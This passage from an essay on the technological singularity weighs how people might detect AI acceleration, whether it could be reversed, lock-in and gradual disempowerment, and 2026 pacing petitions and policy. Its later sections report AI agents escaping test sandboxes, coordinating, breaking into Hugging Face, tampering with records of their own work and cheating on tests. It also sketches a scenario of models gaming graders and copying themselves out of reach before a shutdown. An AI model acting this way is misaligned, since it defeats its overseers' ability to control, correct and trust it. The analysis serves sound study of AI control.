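- Bottleneck: AI does the coding and the experiments but never learns to set up new research programmes, so people hold the pace down.
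- Expanding pie: whenever AI masters one kind of task, further progress turns out to need another kind that only people can do.

All four begin with AI doing more of the work each year, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent at Anthropic fits every one of them.

Toner and colleagues found that each side could also explain away evidence that seemed to contradict it. In 2025 AI systems were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon improve. Likewise, rapid automation of some tasks may mean that the rest will soon follow, or only that the easy ones came first.

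The strongest evidence of self-driven acceleration would be a pace of progress that keeps rising while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay level. Equal improvements arrive at equal intervals in steady exponential growth, but the intervals shrink if each generation of AI systems does better research than the last. No company holds its staff and computing power constant, so analysts have to estimate how much those contributed and subtract it, as METR attempted. A single increase in the slope is not enough evidence, because the arrival of reasoning models also produced one. If AI is now the cause, the slope should steepen again as each new generation of models is used for research.

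A total can also speed up when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic came to make up more of the combined revenue, its growth rate pulled the overall rate up towards tenfold. The same could happen to an index of AI capability if it gave more weight over time to skills that were improving quickly.

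Lewis (2026) raises a deeper difficulty in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Nobody knows whether a rise from 140 to 150 points on some index is the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. If the later points are easier to gain, steady progress looks like acceleration, and if they are harder, acceleration looks steady. Measuring speed against a fixed standard avoids part of the problem. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power developers need each year to train a model to such a standard.

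They also want companies to disclose how they divide spending between staff and computers, the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen such measures, including how researchers spend their time, and warns that none is reliable on its own. If a company's researchers had become unnecessary, several measures would change together, as spending shifted from salaries to computers and staff spent their days reviewing work instead of doing it.

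Even perfect records would take time to give an answer. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell steady growth from acceleration. This observer knows the starting pace, knows exactly how much each improvement would quicken the next, sees every improvement as it arrives and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. The number of improvements needed is roughly

3.19 ÷ s^(2/3)

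where s is the proportion by which each improvement raises the pace. With the estimates that Li and colleagues borrow, an improvement of 1 per cent in capability raises the pace by about 0.39 per cent. The formula then gives about 129 improvements, close to the exact answer of 130. Larger improvements are easier to detect one by one, but they come less often:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the observer can tell | Months left until the model reaches infinity |
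|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are averages, and nobody expects the infinite point in the equations to occur in reality. The size of the steps matters because it determines how much of the acceleration is over before an observer can be sure of it. If progress comes in many small steps, most of the acceleration still lies ahead at that stage, but if it comes in doublings, more than nine-tenths of the time has passed.

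Engineers inside a company see hundreds of small improvements, while the public sees a major new model every few months, which puts the public nearer the bottom of the table. The public also doesn't know the starting pace or the size of the effect. Li and colleagues think that not knowing the starting pace would by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent, though they have not proved it.

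They also calculate how early a response would have to start. Suppose progress comes in doublings and a government needs twelve months to put a measure in place. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, it would have to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In the calculation behind the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, so the government would have had to start before the acceleration began.

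## The claim that past some point no one can predict or turn back

People may recognise an acceleration only when most of it is over. Many writers on the singularity claim, often in the same sentence, that by then no one could foresee where it leads or turn back. But whether people can foresee where a process leads doesn't determine whether they can stop it, so each claim needs its own argument.

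### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the classic case for both answers. He thought that people might create superhuman intelligence in four ways:

- by building computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- through large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single mind
- through links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
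- through biological improvements to the human brain

A ban on AI research would therefore block only one of the four routes. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The essay's abstract makes a bolder prediction of within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. The 2030 date is still four years away. AI already outperforms nearly everyone in some fields, but no system yet exceeds the best people at practically everything.

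He also described how his forecast could fail. Engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. It did not level off then, so the forecast did not fail in this way. At a 1992 workshop he cites, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

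Vinge had met the problem of prediction as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and they had once been able to set godlike minds millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and even stories about empires within the solar system seemed to lie beyond it. A writer can give a character a better memory or more time to think, but not an idea that the writer is unable to have. A forecaster has the same problem with a machine whose discoveries are beyond any human. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would leave people as far behind as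 people left the animals.

Vinge's case against turning back relies on competition. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted machine, which competitors would build. Fisher and Severini call this mechanism the "competition explosion" and note that Vinge had not used it in his 1983 article. The mechanism gives the forecast a different kind of support because it is a claim about how people behave, and people have sometimes restrained their rivalries.

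Vinge made some predictions about what lies beyond his wall. He expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expected machines of roughly human intelligence to survive in humble jobs inside larger systems. He argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but added that people start it, much as a small push sets off an avalanche, and can choose the initial conditions. This advice makes sense only if people can tell, at least roughly, which initial conditions lead to better results.

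### Predicting the result without the moves

Anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur, but the amateur cannot predict the champion's moves. To do so reliably, the amateur would have to play as well as the champion.

On the Elo scale, an amateur rated 800 points below the champion can expect about one point from a hundred games. Yudkowsky used chess this way in 2008 to argue that we can be confident about the outcome of a superior mind's actions without knowing what those actions will be. Vinge had reasoned similarly in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that the singularity would happen than of how it would come about.

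The chess example works because everybody knows the champion wants to win. If a strong player secretly wanted something else, such as to lose, the ratings would not help an onlooker much. Similarly, people could predict what a superintelligence would bring about only if they knew its aims. The argument that power is useful for almost any aim offers a little more guidance, though it does not apply to every system. Physics also sets some limits, because no machine can use more energy than it has. A superintelligence would therefore be only partly unpredictable, mostly because people would not know its aims. That is an alignment problem, which people can work on before such a machine exists.

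Kurzweil goes much further in the other direction. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, which the Kurzweil Library reproduces, he forecasts that intelligence will fill the matter around us and then spread outwards, soon at the speed of light. A few pages later, he admits that it is hard to see past the event horizon. A forecast about cosmic limits may be safer than one about daily life after 2045, but he gives readers no way to tell which of his forecasts this difficulty makes less reliable.

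### How "irreversible" got into the definition

In a black hole, the point of no return and the point where prediction fails are in different places. A traveller could fall through the horizon of a very large black hole without feeling anything unusual. The traveller could never come back, but general relativity describes the rest of the trip quite well, and prediction fails only at the centre. Vinge's 1983 image used the centre, while Kurzweil uses the horizon, mainly as a limit on sight. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he explains the singularity as "an event horizon that's hard to see beyond".

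The word "irreversible" came into wide use separately. In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period in which human life "will be irreversibly transformed", and in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) he wrote that human existence would be "irreversibly altered". The word has a clear meaning in the merger of humans and machines he planned, because if most of a person's thinking took place in machines, removing the machines would destroy most of that person's mind.

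A later definition, which many websites have copied, describes a future point at which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". Kurzweil had applied the idea of irreversible change to human life, but this definition applies it to growth. It is unclear whether irreversible growth means that technology can never slow down, that it can never return to an earlier state, or only that people cannot undo its effects.

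Writers and editors have not used the word "irreversible" consistently since. An undated version on EncycloSearch has "uncontrollable and irreversible" in its short description but "radically faster and uncontrollable" in its opening sentence. Some recent encyclopedia wording omits "irreversible" and refers only to growth beyond human control. In *What is the technological singularity?*, written for IBM, Mucci (2024) uses both "uncontrollable" and "irreversible", and later says that technological evolution is "generally irreversible". If so, irreversibility does not distinguish a singularity from other technological changes, such as the arrival of the telephone.

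According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), Elon Musk declared on 23 February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman said in June that humanity was past it. Klainerman, a mathematician who has worked on the stability of black holes, takes the horizon to mean a point of no return, which AI would reach when it could keep improving itself without people, given only computers, power and data. He doubts that AI has reached this point. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that biologists can also make many components of a living cell and still cannot assemble them into a cell that sustains itself.

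This is a fair objection to the claim that AI already improves itself unaided, but it does not settle whether people could turn back. Competing companies might be unable to stop even if their staff carried out every step by hand, and a fully automatic process might stop as soon as somebody cut the power.

### Five ways in which there might be no way back

People who call the singularity irreversible could mean any of these things:

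- **Knowledge:** nobody can unlearn how to build the machines.
- **Dependence:** society reorganises itself around the technology and can no longer do without it.
- **Rivalry:** each company or country could stop, but none will while the others continue.
- **Political lock-in:** a government or other institution makes its rule permanent.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer correct the machines or shut them down.

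Knowledge of how to make almost every invention is permanent, with or without a singularity. This matters less than people tend to assume, because they can stop using an invention they still know how to make. Engineers still know how to build supersonic airliners, but no airline has flown one since Concorde retired in 2003.

Dependence is common too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one become the standard. Once thousands of engines and wagons fit a gauge, changing it is expensive but still possible. In 1886 the railways of the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, so their trains could run on the northern lines. Dependence usually makes turning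 back harder, but people do it if they have a strong enough reason and time to prepare.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to AI. It describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. The chance of permanent disempowerment is the chance of losing influence multiplied by the chance that, once lost, it never returns. If each were 30 per cent, the result would be 9 per cent. Many people who argue for irreversibility mostly explain how influence would be lost and say little about why nobody could regain it.

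Rivalry is Vinge's reason, and whether it holds depends on what the rivals expect to win. Suppose that two countries would each value a joint halt at 5 points. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains 10 if it keeps control and loses 100 if it does not. If p is the chance of losing control, racing while the other country halts is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110 × p

This exceeds 5 only if p is below about 4.5 per cent. When the risk is smaller, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, as Vinge assumed. When it is larger, each would rather halt if it can be sure that the other has halted too. They may still race, because a country that stops alone faces the same danger from its rival's machine and gives up any chance of the prize. But the obstacle is then mistrust, which inspection and treaties can reduce.

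None of these three kinds of irreversibility requires a singularity, but an intelligence explosion would strengthen all of them. A lead of a few months would be worth more, so rivals would be more reluctant to pause, and society would have less time to prepare for doing without the technology. Political lock-in and loss of control would have much less precedent. Every past ruler who tried to make their power permanent has failed, and no earlier machine has resisted correction by understanding what its operators wanted and working against them. Kurzweil's smooth acceleration does not imply lock-in or loss of control, and even an intelligence explosion would only make them possible.

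### Could a political order last for ever?

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could make a political order last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Dictatorships have ended because dictators died, their successors wanted other things, officials disobeyed, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. AI could remove most of these causes. A digital mind does not age, and an institution staffed by reliable copies of it would have no disloyal officials. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the institution, no outside enemy could overthrow it.

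They also argued that such an institution could preserve its aims exactly, because computers can detect and correct errors in stored data. Suppose it keeps its founding rules in eleven places, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in any year. Every year it compares the copies and restores the version that most of them share. It loses the rules only if at least six copies fail in the same year, which would happen about once in two quadrillion years. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a hacker or a bad software update could corrupt all eleven copies at once.

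Storing the rules exactly does not settle what they mean in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The proposed solution is to preserve the founders' minds, or AI systems that reason as they did, and consult them when new questions arise. This requires better alignment than anyone has achieved. If alignment failed, the AI's aims might become permanent instead of the founders'.

The argument shows at most that lock-in would be feasible. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to gain enough power to attempt it, or to choose it if they could. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the idea in his own forecasts, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), explores a related "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful outcome, in which human-level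 AI concentrates the world's economy and breaks democratic institutions. Such an order would matter even if it lasted only a century, because it would be permanent for nearly everyone now alive.

Some people would choose a permanent change. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a view she often encountered after moving to San Francisco, that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. She objects that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent to this or what democracy would mean afterwards. A handover that people could revoke would answer part of her objection, but they would have to keep the means to do so.

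Lock-in is almost the opposite of the unpredictable future Vinge described. If an institution pursued the same aims for a million years, its broad policy would be easy to forecast. Anyone who predicts both lock-in and an unknowable future therefore has to say what would stay fixed and what would remain unknown.

### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence for good without an intelligence explosion, a coup or any AI that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

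1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
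5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their profits to change the law.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps cannot even feed themselves.

In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. If companies stop needing that labour, they will lose this reason to produce what most people want, unless governments redistribute the income. People might become richer in such an economy while having less and less influence over it.

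The case for calling the loss "effectively irreversible" is strongest for the state. Governments have had to look after their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a population can rebel as a last resort. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need none of these people. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their case. Norway has remained a democracy since it found large oil reserves in 1969, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that a country could protect its citizens' influence by acting before the money arrives.

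*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, suggests how the process might start. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win on efficiency, but their work reflects human values less well than unaided human work does, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. But a person can stop using a chatbot, so bad habits among users are not evidence that the larger loss would be permanent.

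Jedlička mainly objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so he expects many diverging paths, with reversals and open conflict, rather than the single global drift that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

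He is right that a passive public is unrealistic, but his examples also support the people he criticises. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them, while the loom-breakers, whom employers could replace, achieved little that lasted. Resistance therefore works best before the machines can do the job. People who organise while companies and states still depend on them may win lasting protections, but they will have far less to bargain with if they wait until they have been replaced.

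### Three tests from 2026

Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who said of superintelligence that "we cannot stop at this point". Several events in 2026 are relevant to what "cannot" means here.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the network restrictions of a closed test environment and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in about three minutes later. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its newest models, but ChatGPT and its other public products kept running. It decided to abandon the affected training run permanently and begin a new one with more safeguards. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

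The pause shows that a leading company could still stop its own most advanced work, and that the models did not prevent it. So in September 2026 OpenAI had not lost control in the sense of being unable to switch its systems off. The pause is much weaker evidence about whether competition would keep a company from stopping for longer. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles about every four months, as METR's more recent estimates suggest, 11 days is about a tenth of one doubling, and a company can pause that long without falling behind. The pause also reversed very little, since OpenAI gave up one training run but kept its earlier models and everything its researchers had learned.

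After its own agents had escaped from test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the same newspaper. The heads of both companies called for a slowdown, whereas Vinge's argument would suggest that rivals simply race ahead. Governments were less willing to slow down. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Trump's reasoning is almost exactly Vinge's, but refusing to slow down is a choice that a different president or a treaty could change.

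The belief that nobody can stop AI development may make it harder to stop. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. If the staff of every AI company assume that a joint halt is impossible, nobody will design the inspections that would allow one.

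On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A government can therefore take a powerful model out of use, at least when it runs on one company's computers in that government's territory. But the withdrawal only ended access to the models. Anthropic still had them, so they could return quickly. The withdrawal also did not test whether society could give up a model for good, because 19 days is too short for hospitals, banks or armies to find out how much they depend on it.

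Neither method works on a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Jedlička mentions Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of models with public weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the first Llama with selected researchers, somebody posted its weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies, and no company or court could find every copy.

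Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of irreversibility in AI so far, and it has nothing to do with a singularity. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back, as with any other published knowledge. This does not mean that people have lost control of AI in general. The largest models need expensive chips, which governments can track, and a published model stays as capable as it was at release unless somebody improves it. But a developer who wants to be able to withdraw a model has to make that choice before publishing the weights.

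## Must a singularity mean that humans lose control?

Very fast AI progress and a loss of human control can each happen without the other, although speed probably makes a loss of control more likely. Much of the fear about the singularity comes from treating the two as one event. Meta, for example, lost the power to withdraw its first Llama model in March 2023, when no intelligence explosion was under way.

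### Four possible futures

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress | Ten years of advances in 17 months, with outside tests of every generation | Ten years of advances in one, with hurried tests to stay ahead of a rival |
| Gradual progress | A new generation every two years, while engineers investigate accidents and repair faults | A slow handover of essential services to systems that nobody can afford to switch off |

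Suppose a company automates its research and can now make ten years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. It could produce ten generations of AI systems in that year, one every 5.2 weeks. Outside evaluators test each generation for two weeks before it may work on its successor, and the company has to stop if they find a serious fault. The tests add 20 weeks, so the ten generations take 72 weeks instead of 52, which is still about seven times the old pace. If one generation failed and took three months to repair, the total would be 85 weeks, or about six times the old pace. If the tests are good enough to find the faults, people can still correct the last system and shut it down.

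Now suppose the company has a rival one month behind, so it cuts the tests to two days. The third generation has learned to produce work that its graders rate highly, which is not quite the same as doing what people want. It helps to train the fourth, which inherits the fault. By the eighth generation, AI systems are also running the tests. When the staff notice the problem and order a shutdown, copies are already running on computers outside the company, and nobody can reach them all.

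Progress could also follow Kurzweil's steady curve, with a new generation of machines every two years. When systems fail and people die, investigators publish the causes, as they do after plane crashes, and engineers correct the next generation before its release. After forty years the machines have transformed human life, which could count as a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, but people can still switch them off.

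In the last scenario, the people who run a country's power grid, hospitals and courts each year hand over to AI 5 per cent of the decisions they still make. After 30 years people make 21 per cent of the decisions, and after 60 years fewer than 5 per cent. Every step saves money and none is alarming. But the engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and eventually, if the system acts against the operators' wishes, they cannot shut it down without cutting off everyone's electricity. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

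An explosion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of control. But these are only possibilities, and someone who thinks that explosions nearly always end badly can accept all four. How much speed matters depends on the probabilities. For illustration, say that an explosion has a 30 per cent chance of happening, that people would lose control in 40 per cent of explosions, and that they would do so in 5 per cent of gradual futures. The total risk is

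0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5 per cent

and more than three-quarters of it comes from explosions. Ruling out an explosion would cut the total to 5 per cent, while halving the danger at both speeds would cut it only to about 8. If people lost control in just 10 per cent of explosions, the total would be 6.5 per cent, and halving the danger at both speeds would do more good than preventing an explosion. People who agree that speed and control are separate can thus still disagree about whether slowing AI down should come first.

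### From intelligence to power

Luuk lists five conditions that must all hold for the fast route to catastrophe. A superintelligent system has to exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control over things in the world, and have enough control to cause a catastrophe. Finally, the system or whoever directs it has to misuse that power. These conditions are not independent, because a more intelligent system would probably learn faster and also gain control more easily. Multiplying their separate chances therefore makes catastrophe look too unlikely. If each condition had an even chance, for example, the result would be about 3 per cent.

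Luuk also points out that a system needs little intelligence to do great damage if people have given it enough authority. He therefore recommends limiting what AI systems are allowed to do and which secrets they can read, and considers these limits more important than limits on intelligence. One such limit is to require outside approval for certain actions. Waiting for approval slows a fast system proportionally more than a slow one. If a superintelligent system finishes a job in one hour and an ordinary one takes 100, a day's wait raises these times to 25 and 124 hours, shrinking the lead from a hundredfold to about fivefold. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, such checkpoints cut a superintelligent agent's lead over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

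The simulated agents always wait for permission, but real ones might not. The people who give permission would also be under pressure to hurry, because each day of waiting would hold up more progress as research sped up.

### What speed does to oversight

People check, learn and pass laws at about the same rate however fast AI advances. Suppose a company's staff can properly review 100 changes to its AI systems each week, and its AI researchers at first propose 100. If the number of proposals doubles every three months and the number of reviewers stays the same, after a year the reviewers will receive 1,600 a week and can properly review only about 6 per cent of them. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, imagines a head of research in this position. She is still reading one AI-written report on the next generation of models when another arrives.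 According to the reports, two years of work now takes two weeks, but she has no independent way to check this.

Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from accidents. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and outside investigators reported on it in August. At ten times the present pace, the company's systems would advance during a one-month inquiry by as much as they now do in ten months, and the findings might no longer apply.

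AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, each generation of AI would get as much safety work as before. But suppose that all other AI research becomes ten times as fast, while half of safety research consists of human judgement that AI cannot speed up. Even if the other half becomes ten times as fast, safety research speeds up only 1.8 times, and each new generation gets 18 per cent of the safety work it would have had. Extra chips would help only with the half that AI can do. To make up the shortfall, the company would have to recruit many more people or slow down its other research.

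AI can be most useful where people can check its results. For example, researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether an AI inspector finds it. An inspector that passes this test might still miss the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. Deciding which faults to look for takes judgement, and AI has been weaker at research judgement than at running experiments. Safety research may therefore be harder to automate than work on making models faster, where a computer can score every attempt.

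### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. The agents instead coordinated with one another and gained internet access without permission, according to Chan and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's reports and an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they were trying to cheat on the test.

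OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models afterwards, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Three days earlier, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

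Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not a singularity. The agents had escaped, but they were trying to complete a task that people had given them rather than setting their own goals. They could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

The shutdown is good evidence that OpenAI still had the most important kind of control. The fact that people assigned the task is less reassuring, because those who warn about superintelligence have long argued that a machine could do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Cheating on an assigned test is a small example of this.

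Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have reported incidents in their own security tests. Test agents given hacking tasks behave differently from an assistant that answers emails, so we can't tell from these cases how often ordinary systems exceed their instructions. But the cases are evidence that control can partly fail at the present pace of AI development, without an intelligence explosion.

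Recent generations of AI systems have also been harder to oversee than earlier ones, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), the AI Security Institute told the British government that present safety techniques have "significant limitations". It found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Such evidence may be impossible to get before those systems exist, which is a reason to test each generation before building the next.

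### Petitions, red lines and a tipping point

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Pachocki, Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the petition.

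The signers wanted the option of a slowdown, without asking for one yet, because each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this rivalry to a game in which each side does better by competing, although both would gain if neither competed.

The heads of an industry rarely ask a government to help restrain it, and the request suggests that many insiders take the danger seriously. It also shifts part of the responsibility to the government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing a mechanism before the government became involved. In September, the legislators behind three American state laws on AI safety similarly called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for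 pacing their work, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

An earlier statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dealt with control directly. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it in Beijing in March 2024, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One of the five red lines is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. This covers both making exact copies and building new systems of similar or greater ability. The signers wanted developers to be required to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and they called for at least a third of research budgets to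 go to safety.

This red line does not depend on speed. It permits an intelligence explosion if people approve and assist with every round of improvement, and forbids even slow self-improvement if they do neither. Its weak point is the phrase "explicit human approval". A manager who signs a report she has had no time to read has explicitly approved the next generation but exercised no control over it. The rule would protect people only if approval required somebody to understand what they were approving.

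Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize finding out how much AI research is automated, developing ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one.

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before the public sees them, so an intelligence explosion could begin without outsiders noticing. For outsiders to notice, companies would have to report how much research AI does, how they divide their spending and what incidents occur. Independent inspectors might also work inside the companies, as government inspectors already do in American nuclear plants.

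To limit an intelligence explosion, governments could cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or require a company to have adequate monitoring before it continues. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular kinds of AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every company except the one it favours.

Preparing to adapt includes making emergency plans, speeding up government decisions, improving medical defences and setting up safeguards to keep the government's own use of AI within the law. Most of these measures would also be useful if progress stayed gradual. A cap on capabilities, however, is mainly meant to prevent or slow an explosion, and it would have major drawbacks if none was coming. There is a stronger case for having a cap ready than for using it now. Chan and colleagues argue that preparation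 has to happen in advance, since AI would advance faster than governments normally make policy.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, by which he meant the moment when AI could improve itself without human direction. He quoted the AI Security Institute's conclusion that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, including the qualification that this remained "highly uncertain". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which announced the policy to the public, left out that qualification.

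Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

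All four concern the control or use of AI, and none limits how fast it may advance. But the speed of progress affects whether they would come in time. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, almost a year after Burnham spoke, and he accepted that the world could not wait for it. If AI advanced at twice its old pace, it would make about two years' worth of progress before the summit, and at ten times the old pace, it would make almost ten years' worth.

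Official discussion of the idea has also begun in China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a warning in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". The article did not call for slowing down, and some people may read it as the journal's opinion, not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take its phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

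Many Americans share the fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People can be concerned about a danger without expecting it, so the 73 per cent should not be read as the share who expect AI to threaten human survival.

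Most of the recent change in Americans' concern about AI ending humanity has come from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45 per cent to 44. If the gap keeps widening, it may become harder to pass laws that both parties support, even though neither side's voters have become much less worried.

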